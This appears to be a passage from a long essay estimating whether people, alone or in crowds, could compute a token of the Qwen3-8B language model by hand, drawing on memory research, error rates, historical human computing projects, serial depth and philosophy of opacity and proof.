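Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, gave 34 people a similar task with models that drive a simulated car. Each person calculated the car's acceleration and lane change from a list of inputs, three times each with a decision tree, a tree written as a paragraph, and a neural network. People were more accurate with the decision tree than with the network, and much faster with either form of the tree than with the network.

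People were fastest and most accurate on the first of the three trials, although Paleja and colleagues had expected practice to help. They suggest that people may have grown tired, or that the first questions were easier because there were fewer cars on the road. With only three trials per model, the experiment can't show the effect of weeks of practice. But if people did tire over three short calculations, they would probably struggle to keep going through billions of multiply-adds.

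### Four items and 4,096 numbers

Working memory holds the few things a person is thinking about at a given moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can remember about seven items in short-term tests. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant seven only as a rough estimate and that the real limit is three to five "chunks". A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one, such as the letters of a familiar word.

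Experts ease this limit by grouping items into chunks. Chess masters remember positions well because they recognise whole groups of pieces that a beginner sees one by one. But a neural network's activations form no patterns that a person already knows, so each number takes up at least one chunk. Qwen3-8B passes a list of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, about a thousand times what working memory can hold.

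Trained memorisers can store much more than four items, but only slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey of how fast people take in and use information, reports a record of 1,467 binary digits memorised in five minutes. Qwen published its weights with 16 binary digits each, so the record is equivalent to memorising 92 weights. At the same pace and precision, memorising one list of 4,096 activations would take 3.7 hours, and the forward pass changes the list twice in every layer, or 72 times in all. Zheng and Meister found little evidence that photographic memory exists, and they point out that anyone who had it would easily win memory contests.

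A single multiply-add requires much less memory and attention. The person has to remember which weight comes next, but the calculator keeps the running total and everything else can be written on paper.

### What paper can hold

A page of small print with 50 lines of 40 numbers holds 2,000 numbers. At that density, nearly all the pages needed would hold weights, and the calculation for one token would take up relatively few.

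| What the person keeps | Numbers | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| The list that passes between layers | 4,096 | 2 |
| Results of the first two sets of units in a feed-forward block | 24,576 | 12 |
| Keys and values of one token, all layers | 73,728 | 37 |
| The result of every unit in one forward pass | 1.55 million | 776 |
| All the weights | 8.19 billion | 4.1 million |

The person needs only a few pages of activations at any moment, and a complete record of every unit's result would fit into two thick books. But the weights, printed double-sided, would need about 200 metres of shelf. At 10 seconds per multiply-add, one page of weights would take five and a half hours.

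The number of keys and values grows with the text. For the 10-token question and its 100-token answer, they would fill about 4,000 pages. For the longest text Qwen3-8B can handle, they would fill 4.8 million pages, more than the weights would.

Paper therefore solves the storage problem, given a large building, but it does not let a person think about more numbers at once. Someone in the middle of layer 20 could find any earlier result on its page and still have no idea how the 4,096 numbers on the desk relate to the question. Lipton's stricter description of simulatability requires that a person be able to contemplate the whole model at once, which no filing system makes possible.

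Mathematicians also get around the limits of memory by inventing notation. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by human cognition*, argues that mathematicians pack many objects into one symbol because human working memory is small. One of her examples is a system of linear equations, which can fill a page but can be written as *A***x** = **b** when a single letter stands for all the coefficients. The same notation reduces a layer's query product to **q** = *W***x**, which is easy to hold in mind although it stands for 16.8 million multiply-adds.

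The line describes the query product of any transformer, even an untrained one that produces gibberish. Everything specific to Qwen3-8B is in the values of *W*, which still fill about 8,400 pages for this product alone. Notation lets a person understand the procedure, but it doesn't explain why the model gives one next token a higher probability than another.

Grouping could go further if the groups meant something. Aenugu considers a person who can handle only *C* items at a time. Aenugu arranges *N* items in a hierarchy with *C* items in each group, which takes about log *N* / log *C* levels. A list of 4,096 numbers in groups of four needs exactly six levels, because 4⁶ = 4,096, so a person could find any number by choosing among four options six times. But a hierarchy helps with understanding only if the person can describe each group as a unit, without listing its members. Dividing the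 4,096 numbers into fours in list order would not produce such groups.

### Ten bits a second

Paper also doesn't help people absorb numbers faster. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second, whatever they are doing. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ such options. To find the rate for an activity, Zheng and Meister work out how many different actions a person could have taken, convert that number into bits, and divide by the time the activity took.

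A fast typist presses ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each new letter adds only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorise its arrangement first. One record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, and since the cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, that is about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards managed 18 bits a second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits a second, and recognising objects at a glance can reach 50.

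The rate counts only differences that matter to the task. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain implants, Jiang (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. Jiang also notes that all the measurements come from behaviour, so a person's thoughts might run faster than their actions.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection to the estimate's scope from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of the information a person processes. Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to a news item from Case Western Reserve University (2025), where he works. Anthony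 Zador, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the research, told Scientific American that nature seems to have put a speed limit on conscious thought. Calculating from a page of weights is a conscious task, so the dispute over movement hardly affects it.

A page of weights is also hard to read quickly. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, because they normally rely on predicting what comes next. A person reading weights can predict almost nothing about the next one from the last. If a weight and an activation carry 16 bits each, a person reading at 10 bits a second needs about three seconds to take in the pair. At the pace of 10 seconds per multiply-add, that leaves about seven seconds for pressing keys. To keep up a pace of one second, the person would have to read digits as fast as people read prose.

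Suppose the person skips the arithmetic and only reads the weights of Qwen3-8B. At 16 bits each, the weights contain 131 billion bits. Reading them without a break would take 415 years at 10 bits a second, or 92 years at 45 bits a second, the fastest rate for reading. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who learned at full speed day and night for 100 years would take in about 30 billion bits, less than a quarter of the total. Nobody could learn the model weight by weight, so knowing the whole model would require a much shorter description of it.

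People also think about one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could consider them all at once would have a great advantage. The 4,096 units of a query product don't depend on each other's results, but one person still has to calculate them one after another.

### Attention over a long calculation

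Multiply-adds are so easy that a person who did them for a long time would probably make more errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reproduces a table from Swain and Guttman (1983) showing how much working conditions raise a person's normal error rate. On step-by-step tasks, skilled workers make twice as many errors under moderately high stress as under the best conditions. The error rate also doubles under very low stress, when the work doesn't demand enough of them. A person who has done nothing but multiply-adds for a year is probably working under very low stress.

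Practice prevents only some errors. According to the same table, novices make at most about twice as many errors as skilled workers, and Panko reports that error rates barely fall after the first six months. People can't rely on more careful thought either, because they find concentrated thinking exhausting and can keep it up only briefly.

In 1614 John Napier introduced logarithms, which turn multiplications into additions. In a passage that Aenugu quotes, Napier explained that he wanted to escape the tedium of long calculations and their "many slippery errors". Aenugu thinks boredom is useful because it drives people to look for shorter methods, but someone who has agreed to carry out every calculation of a forward pass has to put up with the boredom without using a shorter method.

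### How errors add up

Let *e* be the probability that a person gets one step wrong. If errors strike independently, the probability that *N* steps are all correct is

(1 − *e*)^*N*,

and the expected number of errors is *e* × *N*. The next table assumes one error in every thousand multiply-adds. At 10 seconds each, that is about three errors in an eight-hour day.

| Calculation | Multiply-adds | Chance of no error | Expected errors |
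|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network | 6 | 99.4% | 0.006 |
| Just under three hours of work | 1,000 | 37% | 1 |
| First unit of Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Three and a half days of work | 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 10 |
| One token from Qwen3-8B | 7.57 billion | practically zero | 7.6 million |

The chance of an error-free token, written as a decimal, would begin with about 3.3 million zeros. To have an even chance of completing the forward pass without an error, the person would have to average no more than one error per 11 billion or so multiply-adds.

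People probably make errors in clusters, when they are tired or distracted. Clustering makes long faultless stretches more likely than the formula implies, but it doesn't change the expected number of errors, which depends only on the average rate.

One error in a thousand is a generous assumption. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) puts the accuracy of mechanical actions such as typing at 99.5% to 99.8%, or two to five errors per thousand actions. If the same rates apply to each of the dozen or so keystrokes in a multiply-add, 2% to 6% of multiply-adds would contain a slip. Panko's later review gives fairly similar error rates of 1% to 5% for simple mental work such as writing and calculating. At those rates, the forward pass would contain 76 million to 378 million errors.

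Such rates also help to explain the results of Slack and colleagues. A person who gets 1% to 5% of the steps wrong would complete the calculation for an 18-weight network without an error only 40% to 83% of the time, even before counting misunderstandings of the worksheet. Errors are more common in business spreadsheets, which are far longer. Panko's later review covers 85 spreadsheets that professionals had inspected for several days each, and 94% contained errors.

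### Rounding and misplaced decimal points

Many inexact numbers are harmless. Computers that run Qwen3-8B constantly round their results, and a person who keeps three significant digits of every product does much the same.

If a unit has 4,096 inputs and its products are all about the same size, *p*, with random signs, the products largely cancel, and their total is typically about √4,096 × *p*, or 64*p*. The rounding errors also have random signs, so they cancel in the same way. If each product is off by 0.1%, the total is typically off by about 0.1% too. Rounding changes the next token only if two tokens have almost the same score.

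A misplaced decimal point is a much larger error. Entering one product at ten times its size changes the total by 9*p*, about 14% of its typical value. If the point is off by two places, the total changes by 99*p*, which is more than its typical value. A wrong sign changes it by only 2*p*, or 3%. Losing one's place is worse than most errors in a single entry. Someone who skips a line halfway through the list multiplies each of the remaining 2,048 weights by the wrong activation, which changes the total by about 64*p*, as much as its typical value.

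One wrong total among 4,096 would seldom matter, because it is only one of thousands of inputs to the next product, and a 14% error in it changes each new total by about 0.2%. But if the person makes one error per thousand multiply-adds, a unit with 4,096 inputs contains four errors on average, and 98% of such units contain at least one. If all four were decimal points placed one position too far to the right, the total would typically be off by 28%. Almost every number the person passes on would then be wrong to some degree, and the person would add new errors in each of the 36 layers. The right token might still get the highest score, but the person would have no good reason to believe that it had.

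### What checking costs

The easiest check is to reread the work. Panko's earlier review reports that people find 85% to 99% of typing slips this way, which would still leave between 76,000 and 1.1 million of the 7.6 million errors. People are worse at finding errors of reasoning. The earlier review reports that a software inspector working alone finds 40% to 60% of the errors in a program and a group finds 70% to 80%. His later review puts the figure for a lone inspector at 20% to 40%. Software teams have to spend roughly a third of their time on testing and inspection to catch a reasonable share of errors. If checking also took a third of the person's time, one token would take about 15,800 working years instead of 10,500.

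Doing every calculation twice and comparing the results is more reliable, provided the person compares them often. Only 1.7% of attempts at a 4,096-input unit are free of errors, so someone who compared only the final totals would need about 120 attempts on average to get two correct ones. About 90% of batches of 100 multiply-adds are correct, so someone who writes down and compares a subtotal after each batch needs only 2.2 attempts per batch on average to get two correct subtotals. At that rate, one token takes about 23,000 working years.

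Requiring two matching subtotals would still let some errors through. Two attempts go wrong at the same multiply-add about once in a million times, or 7,600 times in a forward pass. If one in ten of these produced the same wrong number, for instance because the person misread the same smudged digit twice, about 760 errors would survive. Requiring three matching subtotals would probably remove them all, but one token would then take nearly 35,000 working years.

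## Would a crowd of people remove the obstacle?

One person would need thousands of years to compute a single token, but large calculations have usually been divided among many people. In 1922 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that tens of thousands of people calculate the world's weather together.

### Richardson's forecast factory

Weather forecasters of Richardson's day looked for past weather that resembled the present, but Richardson wanted to calculate future weather from physical equations. He tried this during the First World War, while driving ambulances near the front. Starting from the weather on the morning of 20 May 1910, he worked out by hand how pressure and wind would change at two points. The result was inaccurate, which the Met Office's *Celebrating Lewis Fry Richardson and his legacy* attributes to the data, not the method.

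Richardson wrote that the work took him "the best part of six weeks". Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, checked this against Richardson's estimate that 32 practised people, each ten times as fast as he had been, could do the same calculation in three hours. By that estimate, Richardson alone would have needed 32 × 3 × 10 = 960 hours, or about 23 hours a day for six weeks. Lynch thinks he more likely spent about ten hours a week on it for two years.

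For the whole globe, Richardson counted 2,000 areas like the one in his trial. With 32 people for each, he needed 64,000. But the grid he described has 6,400 such areas, according to Lynch, who suspects that Richardson counted only one hemisphere and left out the tropics. The full globe would take 204,800 people, and they would calculate the weather only as fast as it happened. Calculating five times faster, to produce a useful forecast, would take more than a million people.

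Richardson imagined his staff in a round hall with a map of the world painted on its walls. Each person works on one equation, or part of one, for one region, and illuminated signs show the results to people in neighbouring regions. A man on a tall pillar shines a rosy light on regions getting ahead and a blue light on those falling behind. *Lewis Fry Richardson*, a page from the Paris university ENS, reprints his description. Nobody built the hall, but ThatsMaths' *Richardson's Fantastic Forecast Factory* (2016) notes that it closely resembles a modern parallel computer, in which many processors work on one problem at once.

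### An office of 450 human computers

A smaller organisation of this kind, the Mathematical Tables Project, began in New York in 1938 as a US government scheme to employ people who had lost their jobs in the Depression. By 1946 it had produced 37 volumes of tables of logarithms, exponentials and other functions. According to NIST's *Prehistory*, it had about 450 staff at its peak, more than any other computing organisation in the world.

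Most of the project's workers had little mathematical training. Gertrude Blanch, the chief mathematician, and her planning committee broke each calculation into worksheets of simple steps. Most workers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two people divided. Because many workers did not understand negative numbers, they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative numbers in red. According to a sign on the wall, black plus black made black, red plus red made red, and any sheet with a mixed sum was to go to another group.

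Blanch could not rely on repeated calculations to catch errors, because different people who use the same method tend to make the same mistakes. The MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article by David Alan Grier, describes her solution. Workers subtracted each number in a finished table from the next, then did the same with the differences, and so on. For the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, the differences are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and the differences between those are all 2. If someone had written 17 instead of 16, the second set of differences would be 2, 3, 0 and 3, which would reveal the error.

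People can check a mathematical table for errors by comparing neighbouring entries, because the entries change smoothly from one to the next. The activations of neighbouring units in a network follow no such pattern, so people running a forward pass by hand would have to check their work by repeating it.

At 10 seconds per multiply-add, 450 people would need 23 working years to compute one token from Qwen3-8B. A larger staff would be faster, but only up to a point, because some steps cannot begin until others have finished.

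### Which steps have to wait

A unit with 4,096 inputs requires 4,096 multiply-adds, which take one person more than 11 hours at 10 seconds each. A crowd of 4,096 people can do all the multiplications at once. Then 2,048 of them each add two of the products, 1,024 each add two of those sums, and so on. Since 4,096 is 2¹², one total remains after 12 rounds of addition. The whole calculation takes 13 rounds, or just over two minutes if each round also takes 10 seconds.

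A crowd could compute all the units in a layer at the same time, because none of them depends on another's result. But each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so nobody can start on layer 2 until layer 1 is complete. The network's serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another, however many people help.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, want to know how much reasoning a model can do before it has to write something that people can read. Their paper, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, gives rules for counting serial steps. Adding two numbers, multiplying them, or applying a function such as a square root to one number each counts as one step. The count for any workable schedule is an upper limit on the number of steps needed, since somebody might find a shorter schedule.

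Serial depth grows far more slowly than the amount of arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth.

### A schedule for one token

The same rules give a schedule for Qwen3-8B. In each round, everyone who has work does one operation, which takes 10 seconds. The table covers texts of up to 128 tokens, which is enough for the 10-token question and its 100-token answer.

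| Part of a layer | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Normalise the list; compute query, key and value | 17 |
| Normalise the query and key, adjust for position, scale the query | 16 |
| Compare the query with every key | 8 |
| Apply softmax and add up the values | 10 |
| Output product; add the results to the list | 14 |
| Normalise the list; first two sets of feed-forward units | 17 |
| Smooth function and multiplication | 2 |
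| Third set of feed-forward units; add the results to the list | 16 |
| One layer | 100 |

The schedule saves 35 rounds per layer by overlapping some of the work. Normalisation divides all 4,096 inputs by the same root, but dividing the total of the products by that root afterwards gives the same result. Some people can therefore calculate the root while the others add up the products. Softmax allows the same kind of overlap.

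The largest stage in each layer is the first two sets of feed-forward units. It needs 2 × 4,096 × 12,288 multiplications, so about 100 million people could each do one. The final scores need 622 million multiplications, which the same crowd would have to do in seven batches of 13 rounds. The 36 layers take 3,600 rounds and the final scores about 90 more. At about ten seconds per round, one token would take a little over ten hours.

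Without the overlaps, the crowd would need nearly 14 hours. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give a formula in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that puts the figure at about seven hours, but they count any calculation on two numbers as one step, and a person cannot always finish one in 10 seconds. They also report that no open model that reasons in text has a depth of more than 17,000 steps. At 10 seconds a step, unlimited helpers could therefore compute a token from any of these models in two days.

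A crowd much smaller than 100 million gets most of the benefit. Each person can do several multiply-adds with a calculator, and then the group combines its totals in pairs.

| People | Time for one token, without stopping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 years |
| 450 (the Mathematical Tables Project) | 5.3 years |
| 64,000 (Richardson's estimate) | 14 days |
| 204,800 (Lynch's correction) | 4.7 days |
| 1 million | 31 hours |
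| 100 million | 10 hours |

Going from one million people to 100 million only cuts the time to a third. Adding more people after that saves at most about 13 minutes, because they can compute the final scores in one batch instead of seven. The 100-token answer would take the largest crowd about 43 days, because each token has to wait for the one before it. A long text adds little to the time if there are enough people. At Qwen3-8B's limit of 131,072 tokens, a token takes six times as much work, but a crowd of about 540 million could compute it in roughly 11 hours.

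### What the ten hours leave out

The schedule assumes that everyone finishes each operation within 10 seconds. In practice everyone would have to wait for the slowest person, and among 100 million people somebody is always slow. Each layer also has five stages that require a square root or an exponential. If looking these up in printed tables took five minutes each time, one token would take about 25 hours.

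Passing the numbers around would probably be harder than the arithmetic. Each number in Richardson's hall had to be visible only in three adjacent zones, but each of the 4,096 inputs to a feed-forward block has to reach 24,576 people, one for each unit. A crowd of 100 million, with one square metre each, would fill a square 10 kilometres across, so they would need signs or telephones. They would also have to hand on every partial sum, and at 10 seconds each, the handovers would add ten hours.

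The crowd would also make about as many errors as one person would, millions per token, and would have to catch them as it worked.

None of these difficulties brings back the thousands of years. A well-organised crowd could produce a token in days, or perhaps in one day.

A crowd would not reduce the total labour. A forward pass still takes 15.1 billion multiplications and additions. At 10 seconds each, they would take about 21,000 working years, twice the figure for one person, who can use a calculator's memory key to combine each multiplication with an addition. Each of the 100 million people would do about 150 operations, or 25 minutes of work, and spend the rest of the ten hours waiting. Including the waiting, producing the token would take more than 500,000 working years of people's time.

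### Has anyone stepped through the model?

Lipton's condition is about a person who goes through every calculation, but each person in the crowd does only about one in 100 million. The organisers know how the schedule works, but that schedule would be the same for any model with Qwen3-8B's dimensions. A defence attorney who wanted to check a model's score would have to trust the crowd, much as she now has to trust a computer.

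People in such an organisation don't need to know what they are calculating. The staff of the Mathematical Tables Project did calculations for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, without being told what they were for. According to the MAA article, Blanch learned to remove every clue from secret work, including the units of the quantities.

Perhaps, though, the condition should not require a single person. LSE's *Who Knows?* uses CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of thinking that a group divides among experts, since nobody there does all the work behind a discovery. The philosophy paper *Group Understanding* argues that a group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. In one of its examples, the USS *Palau* suffered a serious malfunction on its way into port. The crew brought the ship safely to anchor, although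 no one on the bridge could have done so alone or had all the necessary knowledge.

*Group Understanding* acknowledges a difficulty with this view. Understanding something involves grasping how the reasons for it fit together, and it is hard to see how a group could do that if none of its members did. The paper answers that a group's grasp consists in the way its members depend on one another.

People in the crowd depend on one another because almost every operation uses somebody else's result. The processors in a computer that runs Qwen3-8B depend on one another in the same way, and exchanging numbers does not give anyone an explanation of the model. *Group Understanding* also lists abilities that usually come with understanding, such as explaining something in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. A laboratory can explain why a drug works and apply the explanation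 to a related problem. If someone asked what Qwen3-8B would do with a slightly different prompt, the crowd could find out only by calculating for another ten hours, and it could not explain why the model produced one token rather than another.

Other philosophers doubt that a group itself needs to understand anything. In *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, Khalifa and Goldberg argue that "the scientific community understands this" is a loose way of saying that at least one member does, partly thanks to the community, and has shared that understanding in the accepted way. Their example is a paragraph in a review article about how hunger increases aggression in animals. It draws on 12 publications by 67 authors, but one scientist can understand the subject by reading those results, without repeating the experiments. Their argument concerns whole disciplines, and they leave open whether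 it applies to smaller groups such as laboratories. But it suggests that the crowd lacks the kind of findings and explanations that the 67 authors passed on, because its members pass on only numbers.

A research collaboration could instead have each team work out what one part of the network does and describe it in words. One person could then read all the reports and might come to understand Qwen3-8B without stepping through it, if the reports used far fewer words than the network has weights.

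## What would make the obstacle one of principle?

The statement that nobody can step through Qwen3-8B could mean any of three things. The first is that nobody can do it with today's aids, such as paper and a pocket calculator. The second is that no being with a human lifespan and memory could do it, even with much better aids. The third and strongest, which is false, is that no procedure for doing it exists, so even someone with unlimited time would fail.

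### A clerk with unlimited time

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by fixed rules. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, split this person's work into the simplest possible steps to work out what they could calculate. The person writes symbols on a strip of paper divided into squares, sees only a limited number of squares at once, has a finite number of states of mind, and changes at most one symbol at a time. Turing argued that a simple machine, which logicians now call a Turing machine, could do any calculation this person could do.

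The clerk's limited attention span slows the work, but it does not put any result out of reach. Turing remarked that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A reader who had to find Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper would compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off each figure in pencil.

The clerk doesn't need a good memory either. In Turing's most extreme version, the clerk does one step at a sitting, writes a note explaining how to continue, and then forgets everything. For Qwen3-8B, the note might give the layer, the set of units, the unit, the next input and the running total. A successor could follow the note as easily as the person who wrote it, so one clerk could hand the work to the next for all 263 careers.

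The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes the kind of method Turing had in mind. It has a finite number of exact instructions, produces the result in a finite number of steps if the person makes no mistakes, and requires no ingenuity and no equipment except paper and pencil. One example is the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is always true by trying every combination of true and false for its parts. A formula with 33 parts has 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, combinations, which is more than the number of multiply-adds in a forward pass of Qwen3-8B. Nobody could finish that test in practice, but logicians still count it as a method a person can carry out in principle.

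A forward pass meets the same conditions. It has a finite number of steps, which the clerk knows before starting, and the clerk can round each result by the same rule as a computer. For one token from Qwen3-8B, 10,500 working years would be enough. Some problems have no such method, so more time would not help. In the same paper, Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every formula of a standard logical language, whether the formula is provable.

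### Opaque to whom?

At the other extreme, the claim about present aids is true but too weak. Suppose someone invented a calculator that needed no keystrokes and finished each multiply-add as soon as the person had read the two numbers. At the human rate of about 10 bits a second, reading the pairs for one token would still take about 3,400 working years. A device that also did the reading would be a computer running the model.

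The obstacle for a single person therefore comes from human limits as well as from today's tools. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all of its relevant elements at a given time, and essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A proof may be opaque to a student only until she reads it, but a large computer simulation is essentially opaque to everyone because no human can examine and justify every step.

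Another philosopher, Stöckler, had written that anyone could in principle work out a simulation without a computer. Humphreys called such suggestions "a philosophical fantasy". A weather model is useless for forecasting if it takes longer to run than the weather takes to arrive, so ignoring running time leaves out part of what makes it a forecast. Humphreys did accept in-principle arguments for some purposes, such as proving that certain knowledge is unattainable. By this reasoning, Turing's clerk is a poor idealisation for studying what people can know, though it is a good one for studying what procedures can do.

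Qwen3-8B's forward pass fits the definition of essential opacity if every multiply-add counts as a relevant element. But the definition is relative to the knower, so the same forward pass would not be essentially opaque to a being that calculated at a person's pace and had a career 263 times as long as a person's. For human beings at 10 seconds per multiply-add, the boundary falls at dense models with about 29 million weights, and models on either side of it use the same arithmetic.

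Opacity also depends on the available mathematics. Frigg and Reiss had suggested that mathematicians might one day find exact formulas for equations that scientists can now solve only by simulation, and that this would not change how a model relates to the world. Humphreys replied that it would, because the opacity would disappear. Someone with a formula for a planet's position can calculate where it will be in ten years without working through each day in between. A result is therefore permanently inaccessible only if no possible method could reach it within a human lifetime.

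The phrase "relevant elements" is hard to apply because, as Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through*, one can divide a calculation into large pieces or small ones. If the elements of Qwen3-8B's forward pass are its layers, there are only 36, and a person can look at the two pages of numbers each one produces. If the elements are single multiply-adds, there are billions, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant, since a single wrong product would seldom change the next token.

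Durán and Formanek, whose proposal Beisbart discusses, avoid this difficulty by asking whether a person can survey all the steps that justify the result. In effect, a process is opaque if nobody can check by hand that its result is correct. Dividing the work differently does not shorten the check. A person who treated each layer of Qwen3-8B as one element would still need 268 years to check the first layer.

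### Proofs that nobody can check

The idea of surveying comes from a dispute about mathematical proof. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving two neighbouring regions the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Such a map would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer helped to show that a map containing it could not be the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

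Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem had changed the nature of mathematical knowledge. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his reasoning. Traditional proofs convince mathematicians, can be put into formal language, and are surveyable, meaning a mathematician can check them by hand. The 1976 proof was not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime. Confidence in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly, much as confidence in an experimental result rests on the instruments. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first that mathematicians knew from experience instead of by reasoning alone. On his view, a result that nobody can check step by step differs in kind from one that somebody can.

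Several philosophers replied that the difference was one of degree. Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it. If a good mathematician produces a proof too complicated for Teller to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Detlefsen and Luker argued that calculation has always depended partly on experience, whether a person or a machine does it. Swart pointed out that proofs by cases range continuously from those a person can check in their head to those with so many cases that only a computer can get through them.

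People can miss mistakes in a proof even when they can check it by hand. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians took ten years to realise that it was wrong, according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*. Secco and Pereira report that Appel remembered an early talk on the 1976 proof where people over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under 40 could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were.

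Mathematicians eventually got used to such proofs. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes the standards they developed. They publish code that others can rerun, separate the computer's part from the conceptual argument, and supply extra data for checking that the calculations are plausible.

A much larger case arose in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is too long for any human to check, and that the organisation behind Lean confirmed it by machine. To read it all in a 40-year career, a person would have to spend less than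 17 seconds on each line. That is probably too little time for dense logic, but the proof is still much closer to what a person could get through in a career than a forward pass of Qwen3-8B, which has about 445 times as many multiply-adds as the proof has lines.

A proof that nobody can survey may have a shorter alternative. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that mathematicians were still working through it. If the draft is correct, people will be able to survey a proof of the hypothesis, unlike the one in Lean.

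For the calculation, the argument for a difference of degree is stronger. One could build a series of networks from the six-weight toy to Qwen3-8B by adding a few weights at a time, and the person would never have to do a new kind of step. Tymoczko was right that the grounds for belief change along the way, because someone who cannot finish the check has to rely on a machine. But someone who relies on a machine does not necessarily have less reason for confidence. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the four-colour theorem rests partly on experience, yet he thought a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. The same is surely true of a forward pass, because a person would make millions of errors in calculating it.

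The comparison with proofs fails in one respect. The philosopher Bassler distinguished local surveyability, the ability to check each step, from global surveyability, the ability to understand why the steps together prove the theorem. Mathematicians could understand from the overall argument of the 1976 proof why the theorem holds, without checking every arrangement. A description of the transformer design doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B produces one token rather than another, because the same description fits every model of that design.

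### Would finishing the steps be enough?

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows every relevant detail of a simulation and has checked every step. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and know all the values at the step before, without grasping which of them pushed it above 1. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of those values had been different. The people who ran small networks for Slack and colleagues were in a similar position when they had to judge the effect of changing an input.

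Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its results arise. By this standard, even a method with simple rules can be opaque. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells changes by rules that a child can learn, but people find it very difficult to understand how the resulting patterns arise.

The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* starts from Lipton's condition and draws a related distinction between decision simulatability and theory simulatability. In decision simulatability, a person can step through what the algorithm does and arrive at the same output. In theory simulatability, the person studies the algorithm for a few hours, gives up all the material, including the weights, and must then be able to run it with a pen and blank paper, with no time limit.

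The post's example of an algorithm that passes the second test is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose a move by exploring many possible continuations. A person who has learned the method could work through an example on paper, even if it took ages. A large neural network fails because nobody can memorise its weights in a few hours, and without them a person would have no idea how it reaches its decisions. The toy network would pass, but only because its six weights and three biases are easy to memorise, so passing the test with a small network may show only that the person has a good memory.

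The two tests can give opposite results for the same algorithm. Turing's clerk could finish a forward pass of Qwen3-8B but would fail the theory test without the pages of weights. A tree search that examined a trillion positions would pass the theory test, although nobody could finish the calculation by hand in a lifetime.

Lillicrap and Kording, who work on networks and brains, describe the same gap from their own experience in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people who study those lines understand them. After training, researchers have all the network's weights and operations and can inspect any activation. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the numbers. They think understanding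 requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses, and someone who knows those rules doesn't need to go through the games.

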